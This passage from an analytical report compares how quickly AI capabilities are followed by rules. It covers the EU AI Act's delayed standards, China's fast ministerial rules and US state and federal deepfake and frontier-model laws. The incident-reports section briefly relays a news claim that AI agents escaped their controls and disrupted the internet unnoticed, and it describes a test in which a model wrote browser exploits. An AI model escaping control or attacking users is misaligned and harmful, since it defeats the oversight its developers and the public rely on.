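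The index can also help estimate when an ability will spread beyond the leading labs. OpenAI's o1, which the company could withdraw at any time, scored 142.7 in December 2024. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model scored 144.8, and anyone could download it and run it without supervision. The o1 score therefore gave about seven months' notice that such an ability would be available to everyone. For a regulator concerned with misuse, this may be the most practical lead time from any of the AI indicators.

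But nobody can translate a rise on the index from 167 to 174 into a number of jobs, attacks or discoveries. Small differences are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, runs from 159 to 166 and includes the scores of several rivals. High scores do not guarantee competent work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

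### Product launches and incident reports

Launches are the easiest early sign to put a date on, because companies announce them. A launch makes an ability available to the public, so it comes after the ability first exists but before most of the harm. Counting launches is not very informative. Anthropic released four successors to Claude Opus 4.5 between February and July 2026, and each gained between one and five points on Epoch's index. It was hard to tell from the names which step was large.

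Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm but the least timely. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it emerged in the summer of 2026 that groups of AI agents built by leading firms had escaped their controls and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies knowing. Nobody can report an incident on time if the developer doesn't notice it, so a low count may only reflect poor detection. The count also rises when companies look harder.

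A controlled test can reveal a danger before it causes an incident. Epoch had GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and wrote working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone who did the same could attack users who had not yet received the fixes. This warning came after the model had been released and could no longer be recalled.

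### Models the public has not seen

All the public indicators miss models that a lab has built but not released. METR's published horizons cover only public models, and outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic withheld from general release. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. No public score had shown that the model could do this. The same month, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic. An outside evaluator may therefore know much more than it can publish.

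In the clearest case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

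Officials had already given the public a partial warning. On 2 December three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Neither the agencies nor the labs named an algorithm.

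The labs did not reveal whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, so investors could conclude little from their statement. Bitcoin's price rose briefly from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 after the statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Nobody outside a small group can calculate the lag here, because the date of the technical event is secret. The best public clue to how seriously the labs take their findings is that they have moved their switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, well before the federal deadline of 2031. They say the weaknesses do not affect this kind of encryption. A government that hears directly from a lab gets a much earlier sign than any public score provides, but it depends on the lab to share it, and the joint statement mentions reports only to Washington.

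### Do any of these signs predict rules?

All the signs so far concern what AI can do or has done. An analysis of the years 2015 to 2025 looked for a link between public attention and regulation, for both AI and nuclear energy. It combined news coverage from GDELT, a worldwide database of articles, with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. Regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month after it.

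The jump coincided with the largest spike in searches and the most positive sustained coverage in the data. American boiler laws, by contrast, tended to follow explosions. Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the volume of news coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory activity. Search interest also predicted more positive coverage later, but coverage did not predict searches, so journalists may have been following the public more than leading it.

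However, the evidence that attention predicts rules is weak. The statistical tests could not establish whether attention came first or whether news, searches, AI progress and rules all rose together. If the data run from January 2015 to December 2025, the two rates amount to about 14 events before ChatGPT and 37 after, so a few decisions about how to code events could change the early rate considerably. The list also does not separate binding rules from other events. Some of the later events came from work that began before ChatGPT. For example, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT.

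A single jump cannot show forecasters how long the delay between a popular product and a rule usually is, but the contrast with earlier milestones is suggestive. AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, seem to have prompted no regulation directly. AlphaFold 2 solved much of a long-standing problem in biology, yet by the end of 2025 none of the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had a binding rule aimed at AI of its kind. ChatGPT was a smaller scientific surprise than AlphaFold, but over 100 million people used it within about two months. Mass use is probably a better predictor of rules than any test score, though it is one of the last signs to appear.

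Private reports can also prompt officials to act, as they did with the December warning on cryptography, which came before any public concern. The warning arrived within months, whereas the US standards agency took 22 years to start work after Peter Shor's public paper on quantum computers. But officials only had to urge people to adopt existing standards. If the labs had broken something with no replacement, writing a new standard would still have taken the full time, even with excellent notice.

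### Indicators that trigger rules

Legislators can also write an indicator into a rule, so that duties start when a number passes a limit. The rule is then in place before the model exists, so it applies to each new model with almost no delay.

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as an early sign. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or of learning that the model will pass it, which can be before release. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, based on other indicators listed in the Act, including benchmark results and the number of business users. California's law on frontier models sets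 its limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

Compute works well as a legal trigger because developers can count it during training, before anyone can test the finished model. It is also harder to dispute than a benchmark score. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. If a developer's largest training run used 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate of new computing capacity, it would cross the threshold in about two and a half years. Meanwhile, better methods let smaller runs produce stronger models, so the same threshold may miss some models its drafters would have wanted to cover. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, but this helps only if somebody keeps checking whether the number still covers the right models.

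The leading labs have their own triggers, based on dangerous abilities rather than compute. Anthropic's safety policy has required stronger protection once a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has set similar thresholds for biology and cyberattacks. These thresholds track potential harm more closely than a count of operations does, but they depend on tests that can stop being informative, as FrontierMath did. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold, because its tests could no longer rule that out. That caution was sensible, but Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a model that a lab hasn't released.

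## The EU AI Act and its late standards

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Official documents give dates for nearly every step in its history, so each stage of the lag can be measured.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems that affect decisions about people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. Other high-risk systems are embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

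| Date | Event | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 19 |
| 22 May 2023 | Commission requests harmonised standards | 25 |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal publishes the Act | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| April 2025 | First deadline for the standards passes | 48 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
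| August 2025 | Extended deadline for the standards passes | 52 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties | 55 |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes the postponement | 63 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and enforcement begins for general-purpose models | 63 |
| 14 October 2026 | First harmonised standard takes legal effect | 66 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
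| 2 August 2028 | Duties for embedded high-risk systems apply, and the Act is in full effect | 87 |

Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026.

Counting from April 2021, the EU took 39 months to write the Act and will take another 49 to apply it in full, a total of more than seven years. Officials must have started drafting before then, so the real writing time was somewhat longer. The waiting time depends on which technical event we count from. If we count from AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, the EU waited about eight and a half years, and the whole lag until full application will be almost 16 years.

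### The chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which left no obvious place for a model that can draft a contract, write code and tutor a child. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added a chapter on such models during negotiations.

The EU was already discussing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT launched, though ChatGPT probably made the Act's chapter on it stronger. The Council's negotiating position, adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, already had provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament's position followed in June 2023, with specific duties for the developers of large models. Under the final Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also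 assess and reduce serious risks.

The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking it until 2 August 2026, 44 months after the launch. The duties began to apply more than five years after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020.

The lag after ChatGPT's launch would have been much longer if legislators had needed a new bill. If the Commission had proposed one on the day of the launch, and the EU had written and applied it as quickly as it did the Act and this chapter, the duties would have begun in about March 2027, 19 months later than they did. The EU saved that time because a suitable bill was already under negotiation, which was mostly luck.

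### Three years for the first standard

The Act states developers' duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, such as managing risks, using suitable data and allowing for human oversight. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The Commission requested these standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver them and missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

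The August deadline was hardly realistic. CEN and CENELEC open their drafts to public comment in a step called the enquiry. The enquiry for the draft on quality management ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). An enquiry of that length would have taken up most of the four-month extension.

This draft became EN 18286, the first finished standard. It covers the procedures a company uses to govern, document and check its AI systems throughout their life. Sources date it differently because they refer to different events. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, once the Official Journal had listed it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July and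 already called it a harmonised standard, although a company that followed it in August did not yet have a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 almost 38 months after the request, and the listing took three more months. ISO standards in information technology take about 28 months on average. But the final text of the Act appeared only on 12 July 2024, exactly two years before CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard. From that date, they took slightly less time than the ISO average.

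The standards were therefore late at least as much because of the timetable as because of the committee. Legislators allowed less than 25 months between publishing the Act and starting the first high-risk duties. A standard begun on the day of publication and written at ISO's average speed would have appeared about three months after the duties began, leaving companies no time to prepare.

The other standards are still unfinished. Work on the risk management standard began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN (2026) was collecting German comments on the draft until 11 November 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC will adopt the standard around the start of May 2027, and the Official Journal will list it around the start of August.

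The committee's progress looks much better when measured by the number of publications. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. Of the five published documents that the fact sheet lists as major, three are technical reports, one sets out the skills an AI ethicist should have, and only EN 18286 explains how to meet the Act's high-risk duties.

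### Why the committee was slow

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, so a late start does not explain the delay. But for the next three years, the committee was writing standards for a law whose text could still change.

It also could not simply adopt an international standard. ISO and the IEC had published one for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had rejected this standard as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, because the two differ in their aims and in what they mean by risk. For example, a company could manage the risks to itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers, well while its recruitment software unfairly rejects applicants. The Act addresses risks to the applicants, and the draft European standard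 on risk management excludes "risk faced by organizations" from its scope.

The drafts also had serious faults. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against a checklist and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. By then it was too late to fix such faults on time.

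The subject was probably also harder to standardize than usual. A committee can test whether a helmet survives a given impact, but no comparable test shows how much unfairness in a hiring tool is acceptable. The draft standard on risk management requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. This makes agreement easier but leaves the hardest decision to the developers.

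CEN and CENELEC describe participation in their committee, JTC 21, as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. The committee's size is unlikely to explain much of the delay, since the World Bank found that each extra country adds only about three days. Conflict between members may explain more. Companies that sell AI sit on the committee alongside trade unions and consumer groups, and Simcoe found that internet standards took longer when members had more money at stake. But nobody has measured this effect for JTC 21.

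### A smaller group and a vote that committees could skip

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the wider working groups for final comments. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They would then hold comments from the enquiry for the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

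The law firm CMS reports that several members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Publishing before dealing with comments is a problem because companies may build their compliance systems around a text that the committee already expects to change.

The measures do not seem to have saved much time so far. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue record for EN 18286, shows a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not skip that step. With the risk management draft still collecting comments in November, the full set will almost certainly miss its target. The drafting group may have prevented a longer delay, but there is no way to tell how long the drafts would have taken without it.

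### The postponement

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package intended to reduce burdens on business, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The proposal linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the date for embedded systems moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

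Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Official Journal's text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted is also dated 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. Parliament's timeline wrongly dates the adoption to 29 May. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

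In its recitals, the European Union attributed the postponement to late standards and the late creation of national authorities to supervise the Act. It argued that keeping the original date risked raising compliance costs too far. The late standards were therefore a major reason but not the only one, and the postponement might have happened even if they had been on time.

The EU took eight months from proposing this amendment to publishing it, compared with 39 for the original Act. Changing dates is much easier than agreeing on duties, and the approaching deadline left negotiators little choice. They also used the amendment to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over four months after publication. As with the chapter on general-purpose models, legislators could act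 quickly on a new problem because a bill was already open. Such a ban can also take effect without a harmonised standard.

### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards. According to Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. If it sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect in mid-2030.

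The stopgap is a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with comments from companies, academics and civil society. They started in September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline but about three weeks before the duties began. The work took a little over nine months, about a quarter of the time from the request for EN 18286 to its adoption. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused.

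The Code is vaguer than a standard should be. Its eighth commitment requires developers to divide responsibility for serious risks within the company among four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance), give the people in them enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret this one commitment. The study analyses the wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and offers developers a checklist.

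The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A company that follows the Code can use it as evidence of compliance but receives no presumption of conformity. The amendment's recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", although the Commission presents the Code and harmonised standards as comparable tools. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that this was unnecessary.

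For the high-risk duties, the Act allows the Commission a stronger alternative, which is to write its own "common specifications". These carry the same presumption as a standard. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The Ombudsman's request

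Because listed standards have legal effects, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported the group's concern that civil society made up only 9% of the committee's members. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness ran in 2025.

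Both figures could be right, since one counts a single group and the other is the total for four. Outsiders cannot easily check either. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and under the code of conduct members are not supposed to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The committee's agendas and minutes are not public.

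The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and she decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and she made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman published the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

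More openness need not delay the standards further. Publishing agendas, minutes and employers' names would take very little time. The complainant also proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which would have a larger drawback. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission objected that this requirement would exclude the companies that build AI, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

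### Was the delay prudent?

The case for the postponement is that in the summer of 2026 no standard had legal effect, and the authorities meant to supervise companies were late as well. Without the delay, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required and then prove they had complied, which is hardest for small ones. Banks, whose credit-scoring systems are high-risk, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). The bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

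Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment changed little of this. Someone worried about unfair hiring software could object to the delay for the opposite reason, because applicants go without the Act's protection for 16 more months.

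The gap will last longer for some systems. If a company lawfully launches a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

By 2026 the postponement was probably the least bad choice, since the mistake was made in 2024, when the EU fixed the dates without allowing for the time it takes to develop standards. Its usefulness depends on the standards that are still missing. The original plan gave companies about 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the first high-risk duties. If the risk management standard takes legal effect in August 2027, they will have only four months. Because the new dates are fixed, giving companies more time would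 require another amendment.

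## AI rules and standards in China, the United States and elsewhere

China's rules for chatbots took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The European Union's took effect after 32 months, and the US Congress has passed none. The table counts the months from a capability's first public appearance to the adoption of the first binding rule aimed at it. "More than" means no such rule had been adopted by 5 December 2026, and a dash means there is no clear date.

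| Capability and place | First public appearance | First standard | First binding rule | Rule applies from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, Virginia | December 2017 | January 2022 | March 2019 | July 2019 | 15 |
| Deepfakes, China | December 2017 | August 2023 | November 2019 | January 2020 | 23 |
| Deepfakes, US federal law | December 2017 | January 2022 | May 2025 | May 2025 (platforms May 2026) | 89 |
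| Chatbots, China | November 2022 | February 2024 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 7 |
| Chatbots, Utah | November 2022 | July 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 | 15 |
| Chatbots, EU | November 2022 | none | July 2024 | August 2025 | 19 |
| Chatbots, South Korea | November 2022 | — | December 2024 | January 2026 | 25 |
| Chatbots, US federal law | November 2022 | July 2024 | none | — | more than 48 |
| Chatbots, India | November 2022 | — | none | — | more than 48 |
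| AI agents, China | March 2023 | June 2026 | November 2026 | — | 43 |
| AI agents, US federal law | March 2023 | November 2024 | none | — | more than 44 |

ChatGPT was the first chatbot that most people used, though earlier ones existed. The starting point for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, is Auto-GPT, a free program that became popular in spring 2023.

### Why China's chatbot rules came quickly

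The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's launch. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final measures 90 days later, on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

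The agencies did not need the legislature, because China's Legislation Law lets ministries issue rules in their own field, alone or jointly. A ministerial meeting decides on the text and the minister signs it. But according to China Daily's translation, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), such rules may only implement existing laws or cabinet orders, and cannot add duties that have no basis in them. The CAC could rely on the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and two data laws of 2021 for that basis. The final text replaced the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan with a reference to the penalties in existing laws.

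Officials also had most of the regulatory tools ready. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes an online registry where developers must explain how they train and use their algorithms. The CAC built it for its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in apps, and reused it in later rules. The agency finished rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and other generated content, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch.

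The deep synthesis rules covered generated text, so by a strict count China's lag for chatbots is slightly negative. The table uses the July 2023 measures because the CAC judged the earlier rules inadequate. Labels work better for fake videos than for a chatbot's wrong answers, and the rules did not cover services that run offline.

China's chatbot measures came quickly partly because officials had already spent five years on related problems. Party concern about recommendation algorithms dates from a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, and binding rules came only at the end of 2021.

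China's generative AI measures apply to services for the public. Providers must follow "core socialist values", respect intellectual property when they train models, and act on illegal content. A service that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and be registered before launch. The text changed considerably after a month of public comment. The draft had required providers to guarantee that training data and answers were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could do. The final version instead required them to take effective steps to improve quality.

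OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so it may be fairer to measure the lag from a Chinese chatbot's release. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. From that date the lag is negative, and Baidu's users faced a regulatory delay, because a working product had been waiting for permission.

### Later Chinese rules and the missing general law

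The CAC published draft labelling measures in September 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (2025). The final text followed six months later, and the duties began on 1 September 2025. The measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If it is missing, they mark the post as possibly generated when the uploader says the content is synthetic, or as suspected when they find only traces of generation. A user can ask for a file with no visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibility for labelling and keep records for at least six months.

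Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025) reports that the CAC released the measures on 14 March 2025 together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. Companies therefore had both the rules and the technical method for following them five and a half months before they had to comply. Under the EU's AI Act, companies had the rules two years before the first standard. The Chinese approach was easier because one agency could coordinate both texts and a label is fairly simple to specify.

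Rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with users, came even faster. Consultation on the draft closed on 25 January 2026, and five agencies adopted the rules on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in interim measures*. The rules took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026)).

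China is much slower when it needs a statute. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it was preparing to submit a general AI law to the legislature. Its legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A spokesman for the state planning agency promised the same in July (TMTPost, 2026), as did another of its officials on 3 November. The country still has no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The 41 months since the announcement are already longer than the EU took from proposing its Act to publishing it. China's speed in making other rules seems to come more from the powers of its ministries than from its political system as a whole.

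### Deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The news site Motherboard reported on them in December. Within weeks another user released an app that let people without programming skills do the same, and in February 2018 Reddit banned the forum.

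American states acted first. In March 2019, Virginia extended its existing offence of sharing intimate images without consent to cover altered or fabricated images, and the change took effect that July. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes the same year, and California also let people sue over sexual deepfakes.

In China, face-swap videos drew public attention and then official concern. Regulators took stopgap measures for particular uses between 2017 and 2020 while they commissioned analysts to study broader measures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). One such stopgap, in November 2019, required labels on audio and video made with deep learning. The wider deep synthesis rules followed three years later.

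In December 2018 Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill in Congress to make malicious deepfakes a crime. That bill and several others failed. In December 2019 Congress ordered intelligence officials to report on deepfakes, but the order put no duty on anyone who made or hosted them. Meanwhile the software improved and became easy to use. In October 2023 boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one had tens of millions of views before X removed it.

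Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the session ended before the House voted, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or computer-made, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The ban took effect at once. Platforms that host users' posts had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

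The length of each stage depends heavily on which bill counts as the start of writing. If it was the 2018 bill, Congress waited 12 months and then took 77 months to write a law. If it was the Take It Down bill, Congress waited six and a half years and wrote the law in 11 months. The second account is closer to what happened, because the 2018 bill contributed almost nothing to the later text. Either way, platforms had no federal duty until 101 months after the first videos.

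Clear harm occurred in the interval. In the winter of 2025–26, people on X used Grok, the platform's own chatbot, to turn photographs of real women into sexualised images on a large scale. The removal duty would not take effect for about another four months, although the criminal ban already covered many of the people who published the images.

An earlier removal duty would probably have helped victims, but the design of the current one is open to criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the 48-hour limit will push platforms to delete first and check later, and that the Act has no penalty for false requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, supported the criminal part of the Act but objected to the removal system for similar reasons. Several years of debate had not solved this problem, so the need to improve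 the rule does not excuse the delay.

### American states and the federal gap

The US government once acted quickly on the most powerful models. On 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Rules made under executive powers can be revoked as quickly as they are issued, and the lag then resumes.

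California filled part of the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Since 1 January 2026 the law has required large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the first public model above the law's compute threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. On that basis, the law was signed about seven months after the first such model came out and took effect about eleven months after, which is a short lag for any statute. SB 1047 would have applied before such a model existed.

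New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in California's law, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's experience is more like Europe's. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI was due to apply in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the law has since become the test case in a court fight over state powers.

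Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The next month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

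Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Overriding state laws without equivalent federal duties would bring back a lag that California had ended.

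### South Korea, India and the unfinished cases

South Korean legislators began filing AI bills in 2020, but these lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, so South Korea's general AI law applied in full before the EU's.

The Korean Act is lighter than the European one. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. Systems with a high impact on people's lives, such as those used in health care, hiring and loans, need risk management and human oversight. Extra safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act has applied since January, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year,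 so they will start in 2027 at the earliest.

India has no general AI law. The government published voluntary guidelines in November 2025 and said it saw no immediate need for a statute. It regulated deepfakes under its Information Technology Act of 2000. It published draft rules on labelling synthetic images, audio and video in October 2025, adopted them 111 days later, and gave platforms ten days to comply.

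Leaving out countries without a general AI law makes the lag look much shorter. The EU published its law 19 months after ChatGPT's launch and South Korea passed one after 25 months, an average of 22. China, the United States and India still have none after more than 48 months. With all five included, the median lag is more than four years.

### Standards from ISO and NIST

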